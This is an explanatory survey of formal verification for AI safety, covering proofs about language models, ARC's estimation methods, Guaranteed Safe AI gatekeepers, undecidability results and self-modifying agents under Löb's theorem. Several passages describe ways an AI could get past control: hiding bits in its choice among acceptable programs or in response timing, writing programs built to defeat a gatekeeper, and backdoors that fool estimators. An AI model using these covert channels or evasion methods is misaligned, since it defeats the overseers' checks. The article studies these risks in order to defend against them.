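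One proposal is to verify a whole model block by block, by showing that all of one block's possible outputs fall within the input range already verified for the next. So far the outputs don't fit within those ranges. In one layer of GPT-2, the verified range was about five times too small. AI provers could save the most labour here. Claude has written 180 million lines of proof about compiled programs, and a similar effort could go into describing and verifying thousands of blocks. But people designed those programs, and nobody knows whether a trained network has enough hidden structure to make the effort worthwhile.

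"It cannot help anyone build a weapon", like "it cannot deceive", has no formal specification. The same page of chemistry can help a student or a bomb-maker, and a user can split a dangerous question into parts that each look harmless. An exact definition of "help" would have to cover what the user already knows and what they do next. A faster prover doesn't remove the need for that definition, because a prover needs an exact statement to prove.

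**The claim may be false.** GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym swaps that Ladner and Althoff tried, so no prover can show that it is robust to such swaps. When Claude came across a false theorem about a software library, it patched the library. Engineers would likewise have to change the model. Ladner and Althoff did this for the stand-ins by training them with the verifier in the loop, which cut the proved limit on the difference by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature survives a change of wording, probably because GPT-2 itself is fragile.

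### What researchers have proved about language models so far

The largest language model with a proved property has 70 billion parameters, but the property concerns one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible responses form a tree. BEAVER explores the most probable branches first and applies the check to each finished response. The search can stop at any point and the bounds will still hold. For example, if responses with a total probability of 0.85 have passed, 0.05 have failed and 0.10 is unexplored, the chance of passing is between 0.85 and 0.95.

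Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. In one test, the models completed code for 300 prompts, each pairing one of 32 unfinished pieces of code with adversarial instructions. For Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER proved that the probability of the completion passing a security check is at least 90% on 25 prompts and less than 90% on 155. It left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

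This is the same brute-force proof, made feasible by skipping improbable responses. It covers only the prompts that have been checked, and the tree grows quickly with longer responses. The results also depend on the quality of the checks. The security check is a set of pattern-matching rules, and the check for toxic language is another neural network. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", which is why they let the user choose the check. Their method seems most useful for proving that a model is unsafe, which it did far more often than it proved safety in most of their tests.

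Other results cover a model's inner workings. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in the first layer of GPT-2. Earlier research had assigned both the role of spotting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues proved that one head keeps its main target on all 60 test sentences when the numbers that represent each token change slightly, but they could prove this for the other head on only one sentence.

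They also certified that the model's predicted next token stays the same for 20 of 50 inputs when they considered the full vocabulary. However, this relies on an error term that they estimated from samples and then doubled for safety, so it isn't a strict proof. The changes were also at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no different sentence lies within that range.

| Model | Parameters | Proved property | Inputs covered |
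|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-of-four network | 8,320 | Right on at least 95% of inputs, averaged over 151 networks | All 16.8 million |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | A first-layer attention head keeps its main target | 60 sentences, with changes too small to alter a word |
| Five models, including Gemma 2 2B | Up to 2 billion | A stand-in for one layer stays within a computed distance of it | Activity close to that produced by sample texts |
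| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | The response passes a security check with a probability of at least 90% | 25 prompts, responses of up to 32 tokens |

As the models get larger, the proofs cover a smaller part of what they do. None of these results is a capability limit, because none bounds what the model can do across all its inputs.

### Is the trained network the wrong target?

Some formal methods researchers who work on AI security regard compact proofs as close to a negative result. Explaining just 8,320 weights took a research team, and the shorter proofs still guaranteed much less accuracy than the model achieved. The formal methods researchers would rather verify the software around the model, where specifications exist and AI provers already succeed.

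Later work mostly supports them, mainly because the cubic proof relies on a shortcut that works only when there is a single attention layer, and nobody has found an equivalent for the dozens of layers in a modern model. The amount of computation matters less. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the proof would have to examine about 10^14 combinations, which a large computing cluster could manage.

The sceptics have the better case on limits such as "cannot help build a weapon", because the advances optimists hope for would not produce a specification for them. Optimists can point out that the field is young and that people did most of the early work by hand. Crosscoders could automate the explanations, and training could produce models that are easier to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) links transformers to an older kind of formal model that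 already has its own verification tools, though it also identifies computational obstacles. These ideas might eventually yield proofs about narrow properties of moderately large models.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up the worst-case assumption and using heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. For the 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the estimated total would be about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for 100. The estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't grow uncontrollably from layer to layer.

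The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs project, is developing this idea. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes how to estimate the average output of a simple ReLU network without running it. The method starts from the statistical distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution after each layer, including its main departures from a bell curve. For a network with n units per layer, the method is in theory about n times faster than averaging over random samples to the same accuracy. In tests with 256 units per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs that sampling did.

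ARC's method did even better on rare events. Sampling can hardly detect an event whose probability is below one divided by the number of samples. With similar computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with an error below 30%. This could help catch a filter that fails on one message in a million.

So far the method works only on untrained networks with random weights. Training creates the kind of connections that the method leaves out, and ARC expects to need extra information about which ones to track. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that such methods can match any other estimation method, given a record of how training selected the weights. If so, one could predict how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

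ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows these explanations to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would process them. This removes one of the limits on compact proofs, which depended on a person finding a short description.

Paul Christiano, who recently returned as ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He puts the overall chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

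Even a good estimate would not be formal verification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference, defines verification more broadly to include any quantitative justification that a system meets its specification, so a good estimate would qualify. But an estimate that assumes errors are unrelated can fail if someone has deliberately made them correlated, as in a network with a hidden backdoor.

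### Turning a network into a program

Another workaround is to extract the algorithm a network has learned, write it as an ordinary program, and verify and deploy that program instead. For the largest-of-four task, the program is a single line, max(a, b, c, d). Its specification requires the output to be one of the four numbers and at least as large as each of them. A proof assistant can immediately check that the program meets this specification for numbers of any size. The program is right on all 16.8 million inputs, while the average network gets about 13,000 of them wrong.

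With this approach, the guarantee can hold even if the explanation of the network is inaccurate. If the researchers misread the network, the resulting program either fails verification or meets the specification by a different method. Compact proofs lack this advantage because every part of the network that the explanation misses weakens the bound.

Gross and colleagues mention concurrent work in which Michaud and colleagues automatically turned very small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, into programs. A language model is a much less promising candidate for this conversion. It can translate, summarise and answer questions about millions of subjects, and nobody knows a short algorithm that does all this. A program that did the same might have to store as much information as the model's weights and might have no more structure to use in a proof.

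When a task has a clear specification, an AI model can now write the program and its proof directly, as agents did for the compression library lean-zip. This is simpler than extraction because nobody has to look inside the model. Extraction remains useful mainly when a network has found a method that neither people nor AI models know how to write down, such as a control strategy learned by trial and error.

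## Guaranteed Safe AI and the gatekeeper that demands a proof

If nobody can verify a large AI model, engineers can check its outputs instead. A gatekeeper is a component that checks each of an AI system's outputs against a specification before letting it take effect. In the strictest version, the AI system must supply a formal proof with every output, and the gatekeeper discards any output whose proof fails.

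*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its version on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that it will follow certain rules when run. The computer that receives it checks the proof, so the computer's user doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical actions, so that a drone, a DNA synthesiser or an AI chip would not act without a proof. They would let an AI system write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

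*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a broader family of such proposals. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. They accept weaker guarantees than a proof that nothing can go wrong, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

Both papers rely on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof language Metamath written in only 300 lines of Python. They argue that even a superintelligent system could not make a checker accept a false theorem. That holds only if the checker is correct, and two checkers accepted the false Collatz disproof.

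### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the gatekeeper's job among three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an output would affect the world outside the AI system. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the output meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes.

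The specification determines how much of the world the model must describe. The rule that no more than 200 kilobytes may leave a machine needs a model with two numbers, while a rule that no patient may receive a harmful dose needs a model of the human body.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The lowest grade that includes a world model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher grades include models of cause and effect that experts have audited in full, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics. The top grade has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

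A world model can give a set of things that a human driver might do rather than one exact prediction, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for everything in the set. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the specification holds. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

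### One program at the gate

One of the paper's examples is translating old C code into Rust, a safer language. Suppose a C function returns byte i of a network packet, or 0 if the packet has no such byte. The bytes of an n-byte packet are numbered from 0 to n − 1. An AI model has to write the same function in Rust.

The specification requires the Rust function to return the same value as the C function for every packet and every i, and never to read memory outside the packet. In the world model, n is the packet's true length, and an attacker can choose the packet's contents and i.

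1. The AI model writes a function that reads byte i if i ≤ n and skips Rust's built-in safety check to save time. To prove that it stays inside the packet, the AI model would have to show that i ≤ n implies i ≤ n − 1. This is false when i = n, so no proof exists and the program never runs.
2. The AI model changes the condition to i < n and writes a proof with two cases. If i < n, both functions return byte i, which is inside the packet. If i ≥ n, both return 0 and neither reads any memory.
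3. The gatekeeper generates the theorem from the submitted program and the specification, checks the proof, and releases exactly the program it checked.

As in the open-source library project, the AI system must not choose the theorem, and people must control the specification.

Now suppose the surrounding software copies n from a field that the sender filled in, instead of measuring the packet. An attacker sends a 10-byte packet, claims it has 1,500 bytes, and asks for byte 1,000. The condition 1,000 < 1,500 holds, so the function reads memory far outside the packet. The proof is still valid, but the world model wrongly assumed that the sender could not control n.

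An AI system could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable programs. If it can name each of 20 variables in either of two ways, it has 2^20 acceptable programs to choose from, and its choice can carry 20 bits. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, suggests also demanding a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The AI system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on the post pointed out that the system might still signal through how long it takes to answer.

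### Programs that solve a puzzle first

Suppose the only rule in the specification is that a program must never delete a company's backups. Even with unlimited time, no gatekeeper that reads a program's code can approve every program that obeys the rule and reject every program that breaks it.

The reason is the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stopping if it outputs "runs forever". Either output is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

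Now take any program M and build a second program around it:

> Run M in isolation, where it cannot touch the backups. If M stops, delete the backups.

The second program obeys the rule exactly when M never stops. A gatekeeper that could judge all programs of this form would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. (The same difficulty affects proofs about AI systems that rewrite their own code.)

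M can be an ordinary mathematical search. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not such a sum. This short, readable program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. To prove the program safe, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

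Testing doesn't help, because mathematicians have already verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it passed the test every time. A program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed the same test when it performed the forbidden operation at step 1,001.

### Does undecidability rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction with "harm humans" as the forbidden operation. It proves that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm humans, and concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine.

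The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Under this definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A gatekeeper that blocked every output would fail this definition, even though no output could get past it and cause harm. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that never makes a mistake in either direction.

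Alfonseca and colleagues considered the reply that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but rejected it, arguing that a superintelligent machine would use programming languages that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But such a language can express the 200-kilobyte counter, which has a proof of a few lines, as well as the Goldbach program. The gatekeeper has to check only the programs that the machine submits, and it can accept only simple ones. The objection is stronger if people want the machine to act freely in the world, because a gatekeeper that accepts only simple programs would block much of what they want it to do.

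### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asked which rules a gatekeeper can enforce if it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. When a program breaks a prohibition, the number of the step where it does so is enough evidence. If it deletes the backups at step 5,000, for example, anyone can run it that far and watch. But no method can supply evidence of safety for every safe program, because such a method could also confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops, which is impossible.

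Two other common rules are worse, because evidence can't always confirm even a violation. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it knows. With the first secret, it publishes a 0. With the second, it runs M and publishes a 0 only if M stops. If M never stops, the program publishes nothing for the second secret and so leaks which secret it knows. But an observer waiting for the report can't tell whether it is late or will never come, so they can't confirm the leak.

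| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the published report depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

Pérez-Acle also identified exactly which rules about visible behaviour allow evidence to confirm every case of compliance. Whenever a program complies, a finite record of its actions must be enough to show it, and nothing the program does later may change that result. "Write a signed record before taking any other action" is such a rule. Where possible, people who write rules for AI agents could therefore require a visible early step instead of forbidding something forever.

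### A time limit makes the question answerable but slow

Most real systems limit how long a program may run. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. This test always gives an answer, but one might hope to get it faster by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proved that no always-correct gatekeeper can take far fewer than T steps on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code. The program performs the forbidden operation if the gatekeeper approves it before time runs out, and does nothing if the gatekeeper rejects it. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on is wrong, so an always-correct gatekeeper must spend about T steps on this program.

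In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written this way, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this difficulty. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% broke the prohibition, and a 128-step test caught all of them. But an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper can write the kind of program that random generation almost never produces.

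These results also weaken an argument that Tegmark and Omohundro make for requiring proofs. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have finitely many states and Gödel's completeness theorem says that every statement true in all models has a proof. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because one could check every state. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a system has a flaw.

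### A gatekeeper may reject what it cannot prove

A gatekeeper doesn't need to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle writes the condition it must meet as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where O is the set of programs it must approve, A is the set it does approve and P is the set of all programs that obey the rule. The gatekeeper must also be able to recognise the programs in A. If O is smaller than P, it can reject any program whose safety it can't determine, but if O had to equal P, it would again need to recognise every safe program.

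Linux already has a gatekeeper of this kind. Users can add small programs, called eBPF programs, to the kernel, but a verifier first has to prove each one safe. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it accepts. An AI system could also rewrite its programs to make them easier to check. For example, it could limit a search through even numbers to the first million so that the gatekeeper can check the whole run.

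Any sound gatekeeper will still reject infinitely many safe programs. One of them is the program "if the gatekeeper has a proof that this program is safe, delete the backups; otherwise do nothing". A sound gatekeeper never approves this program, because with a proof of safety it would delete the backups. The program therefore does nothing and is safe. Rejecting it does no harm, but crude rules can also exclude useful programs. Pérez-Acle tested one crude rule on every possible machine of a very simple type. The rule, which approves only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

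A gatekeeper enforcing a rule about a single recognisable operation may not need a proof from the AI system. It can let the program run and block the operation when the program attempts it, as the 200-kilobyte counter does. Engineers then have to verify the counter once, rather than verify every new program. A proof in advance is more useful if a combination of permitted steps causes harm, or if stopping halfway would be dangerous, as with a program that controls a moving car.

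### The Kolmogorov-complexity result

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verification has a further limit that more computing power cannot remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

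Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. By the theorem, any fixed, sound proof system has a threshold for n above which it cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x.

To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1 billion. A short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes "P(x) and K(x) > 1 billion" for some x, and print that x. The complexity of x would then be at most a few thousand bits, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

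The contradiction comes entirely from the claim about K(x). Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that such claims are unprovable above a threshold, and adding P(x) to an unprovable claim doesn't make it provable. A gatekeeper has to prove only P(x), so the argument doesn't support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity.

A simple counterexample is a policy under which an output complies if its first bit is 0. Half of all outputs of any given length comply, and most of those have complexity close to their length, yet the gatekeeper can certify every one by reading a single bit. For some other policies, a verifier does have to miss compliant cases, but this is because of the halting problem, not complexity.

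Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, as Tegmark and Omohundro do. But Hasan's paper defines a verifier as a system that accepts a case if a valid proof of P(x) exists. If the paper's conclusion were right, the recommended proofs would be missing in exactly the cases where verification fails. The recommendation is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it.

### Can anyone model physics, biology and people?

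The harder dispute is about world models. Dalrymple and colleagues list applications ranging from software to the climate, and those in the later rows of this table require far more of the world model than those in the first two.

| Application | Specification | What the world model must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | The new program behaves like the old one and has none of the listed security flaws | Permitted inputs and the attacker's powers |
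| Managing a data centre | Customers stay separate, and computation stays within legal limits | Shared hardware and how it allocates resources |
| Screening DNA orders | The machine rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate stays stable and ecosystems stay healthy | The climate's response to each intervention |

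Ammann's reply quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* more than any other critique. Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world will concern only simplified and uncertain approximations of it. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its software, but nobody had a proof that it would land safely. Dickson also argues that a useful model would need detailed measurements of the world's initial state, which are often impossible to get.

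Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Its designers can include more possibilities than the world contains, so that whatever really happens is among them. A proof that holds for all these possibilities then also holds for the real one.

Suppose an AI system controls a heater, and the tank it heats must never exceed 100 °C. The model gives only upper limits on warming, of 5 degrees during a minute of AI control and another 2 degrees after a simple backup controller switches the heater off. The gatekeeper lets the AI system act for one more minute only if the tank is at 93 °C or below. The temperature can then reach at most 98 °C under AI control and 100 °C after the backup takes over. The proof doesn't require a theory of the AI system or an exact theory of heat. But if the real heater can add 8 degrees in a minute, the tank can reach 101 °C even before the backup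 takes over.

Ammann describes a design of this kind, called the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller can still recover. She also recommends monitors that compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to the backup when the two differ. A monitor would help if the heater gradually became more powerful than the model allows, but it might act too late if the first sign of trouble were an 8-degree jump from 93 °C.

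Dickson also criticises the proposal for promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows a specification to set a limit on the probability of harm. This answers the complaint about certainty, but a proven limit of, say, 1% still depends on the probabilities in the world model.

Dickson doubts that anyone could build a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes anything dangerous. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Ammann thinks a much smaller model could suffice, because one could show that a virus cannot infect people by testing each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding that none lets the virus in. This test would also block some helpful gene therapies,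 and she accepts that the wider screening system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

In a comment on her post, Omohundro proposes a simpler rule, under which the synthesiser would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could write that specification today, though they would also have to protect the machine against physical tampering. But the proof wouldn't show that the sequences are harmless. The board would still have to judge that, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence. Dickson is therefore right about proving harmlessness, but a limit can be useful without such a proof, as Omohundro argues.

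The two sides disagree less about AI systems that interact with people than their argument suggests. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. One reader asked how a gatekeeper could stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Another proposed limiting the total number of bits the system may communicate to people, but acknowledged that nobody knows a safe number.

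Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Omohundro replied that AI systems will find and exploit any weakness that a proof doesn't exclude, so defenders have no good alternative. That is a strong reason to want proofs, but writing a world model of human behaviour remains just as difficult.

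The case for gatekeepers on software has since grown stronger. AI agents have proved properties of 123 open-source libraries and of Signal's encryption code, so finding the proofs is no longer the main obstacle there. Dickson had expected AI to get better at proofs, and thought the difficulty lay in modelling the physical world and specifying harm. The library and Signal proofs don't test that claim, because a processor's instructions can be described exactly, unlike a human body.

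### What happened to the ARIA programme

Britain's research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has funded this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers.

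In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, set out a new version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for fine-tuning AI models into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. Commercial models can now write proofs without special training from ARIA, so the money probably achieves more if it improves the tools they use.

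ARIA also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This was a political judgment and doesn't show that gatekeepers can't work. But a gatekeeper limits only the AI systems whose operators install it, so without such an agreement it protects much less than the original plan intended. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where verified software helps whoever runs it even if nobody else adopts the same rules.

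Focusing on cybersecurity also avoids much of the dispute over world models, since the systems to protect are mostly software. Ammann credits DARPA's HACMS work with showing that this kind of protection is possible in principle. The programme still intends to extend formal models to physical systems, including some controlled by neural networks, and to applications such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials.

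Part of ARIA's funding pays for tools that help people review specifications and assumptions. The tools would search for surprising consequences, such as a harmful action the specification permits, and show them to a person before anyone relies on the proof. ARIA is also funding work on how the people affected by an AI system could help decide which risks its specification should allow. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

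## From the Gödel machine to agents that rewrite their own code

A gatekeeper checks an AI system's outputs one at a time. If the system can also rewrite its own code, a guarantee about the present version must still hold after every rewrite. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

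### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for changes worth making. Both programs are stored in memory that the machine can overwrite.

The searcher builds its proofs from axioms, statements that it may use without proving them. They describe:

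- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment and how it responds to the machine's outputs, possibly in terms of probabilities
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The searcher writes a possible replacement for the machine's code and tries to prove this target theorem:

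> The expected utility of switching to the replacement at time t is higher than that of continuing to run the present code.

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so the proof can't contain an invalid step. Once the proof is complete, the replacement takes control. It may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. But a new utility function must score higher under the old one, so the machine can't simply switch to a function that gives it a high score for doing nothing.

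Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose a replacement doubles the speed of one search routine and takes a second to install. If the machine has years left to run, it can prove that switching is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option.

Schmidhuber proved that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else. This follows because the target theorem compares switching now with continuing to run the present code, which includes making any better switch the searcher would find later. If a much better replacement were a minute away, waiting would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

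The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, so they don't lead to a contradiction. The axioms about the environment also have to be true, or the proof doesn't apply to the machine's real environment. An optimal switch can still be unsafe, because the machine maximises whatever the utility function rewards.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

Schmidhuber's searcher tries programs that generate proofs and gives longer programs less time. With ten possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10^20 of the total search time. If that program needs a million steps to produce its proof, the search takes about 10^26 steps, or about three million years at a trillion steps per second. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is useful. Schmidhuber left open which theorems to supply at the start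 to make the search practical.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" (2026) until powerful language-model agents arrived. These agents can now find long proofs, so proof search is no longer the main obstacle. Writing the axioms about the environment is harder. For example, to prove that new code will make it more useful, a programming agent would need a formal model of the tasks people will give it next year, which nobody can write.

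Another difficulty arises if the replacement will also search for proofs and act on them. The machine then has to show that those future proofs will lead to good actions, but a theorem from 1955 limits what it can prove about them.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. Since proofs can be encoded as numbers, T can also express the claim "T proves φ", written □φ. Löb's theorem states:

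> If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T′ be T with "φ is false" as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
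3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can prove this too, so T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

### An agent that cannot vouch for its successor

Suppose agent A manages a company's files and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A could replace itself with agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same T. Under its rule, A may make the switch only if T proves that everything B does will be safe.

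1. By reading B's code, A can prove that B takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe: (B does b) → □safe(b).
2. A needs to prove that B takes b only if b really is safe: (B does b) → safe(b).
3. A general way to get from the first statement to the second is to prove □safe(b) → safe(b) for every possible action b.
4. Let b be "delete the backups", which T proves to be unsafe. If T also proved □safe(b) → safe(b), then by Löb's theorem it would prove safe(b), and T would be inconsistent.

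A also can't prove that B will never delete the backups. If B's rule is all that A can rely on, A would have to show that T never proves that deleting them is safe. That would mean proving that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

B is no more dangerous than A, and a person who accepts T can see that B's actions will be safe. But A can't prove this using T alone. A can still approve a successor with so few possible actions that A can check each one. A Gödel machine can also replace a routine with a faster one that provably returns the same results, because the proof only has to compare the new code with the old.

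### Tiling agents and the partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent built to it can approve a successor built to the same design, much as identical tiles cover a floor. Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle:

| Approach | How it works | What it gives up |
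|---|---|---|
| Weaker successors | A uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, while B uses only T | Each generation has a weaker proof system, so a finite supply of such axioms runs out |
| Counting down | All generations share one system, and each proves only that things stay safe for κ more steps, where κ is a fixed but unspecified number | The agent can't prove safety without this limit |
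| Probabilistic reflection | The system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, accurate to within a tiny error | Exact certainty |
| Expected utility | The agent chooses the successor with the best expected results and doesn't need a proof | The guarantee that every action is safe |

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial solution. The design it proposes requires approximate trust in a successor for a limited period. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities.

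Removing the obstacle entirely would create another problem. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent must eventually press a button, but may wait if it can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed. If every generation could rely fully on the next one's proofs, each could justify waiting, and none would ever press the button.

### Milawa, which replaces its own proof checker

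The theorem prover Milawa does replace part of itself on the strength of its own proofs. As Davis and Myreen explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), it starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning. Proofs for this checker are extremely long. A user can write a checker that accepts larger steps and ask Milawa to switch to it, but Milawa first requires a proof of a "fidelity claim":

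> If the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the original checker would accept some proof of the same formula.

Milawa goes through 11 levels in this way, and each new checker has to be approved by the one before it. At level 2, the checker can regroup a chain of "or" statements in one step instead of the eight needed at level 1. By level 11, it can carry out whole proof strategies as single steps.

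Proofs at higher levels can be much smaller and faster to check. For one moderately difficult theorem, the level 2 proof took up 8.3 billion memory cells and needed almost nine hours to check. The level 11 proof took up 27 million cells and needed under three minutes. An attempt to construct a level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

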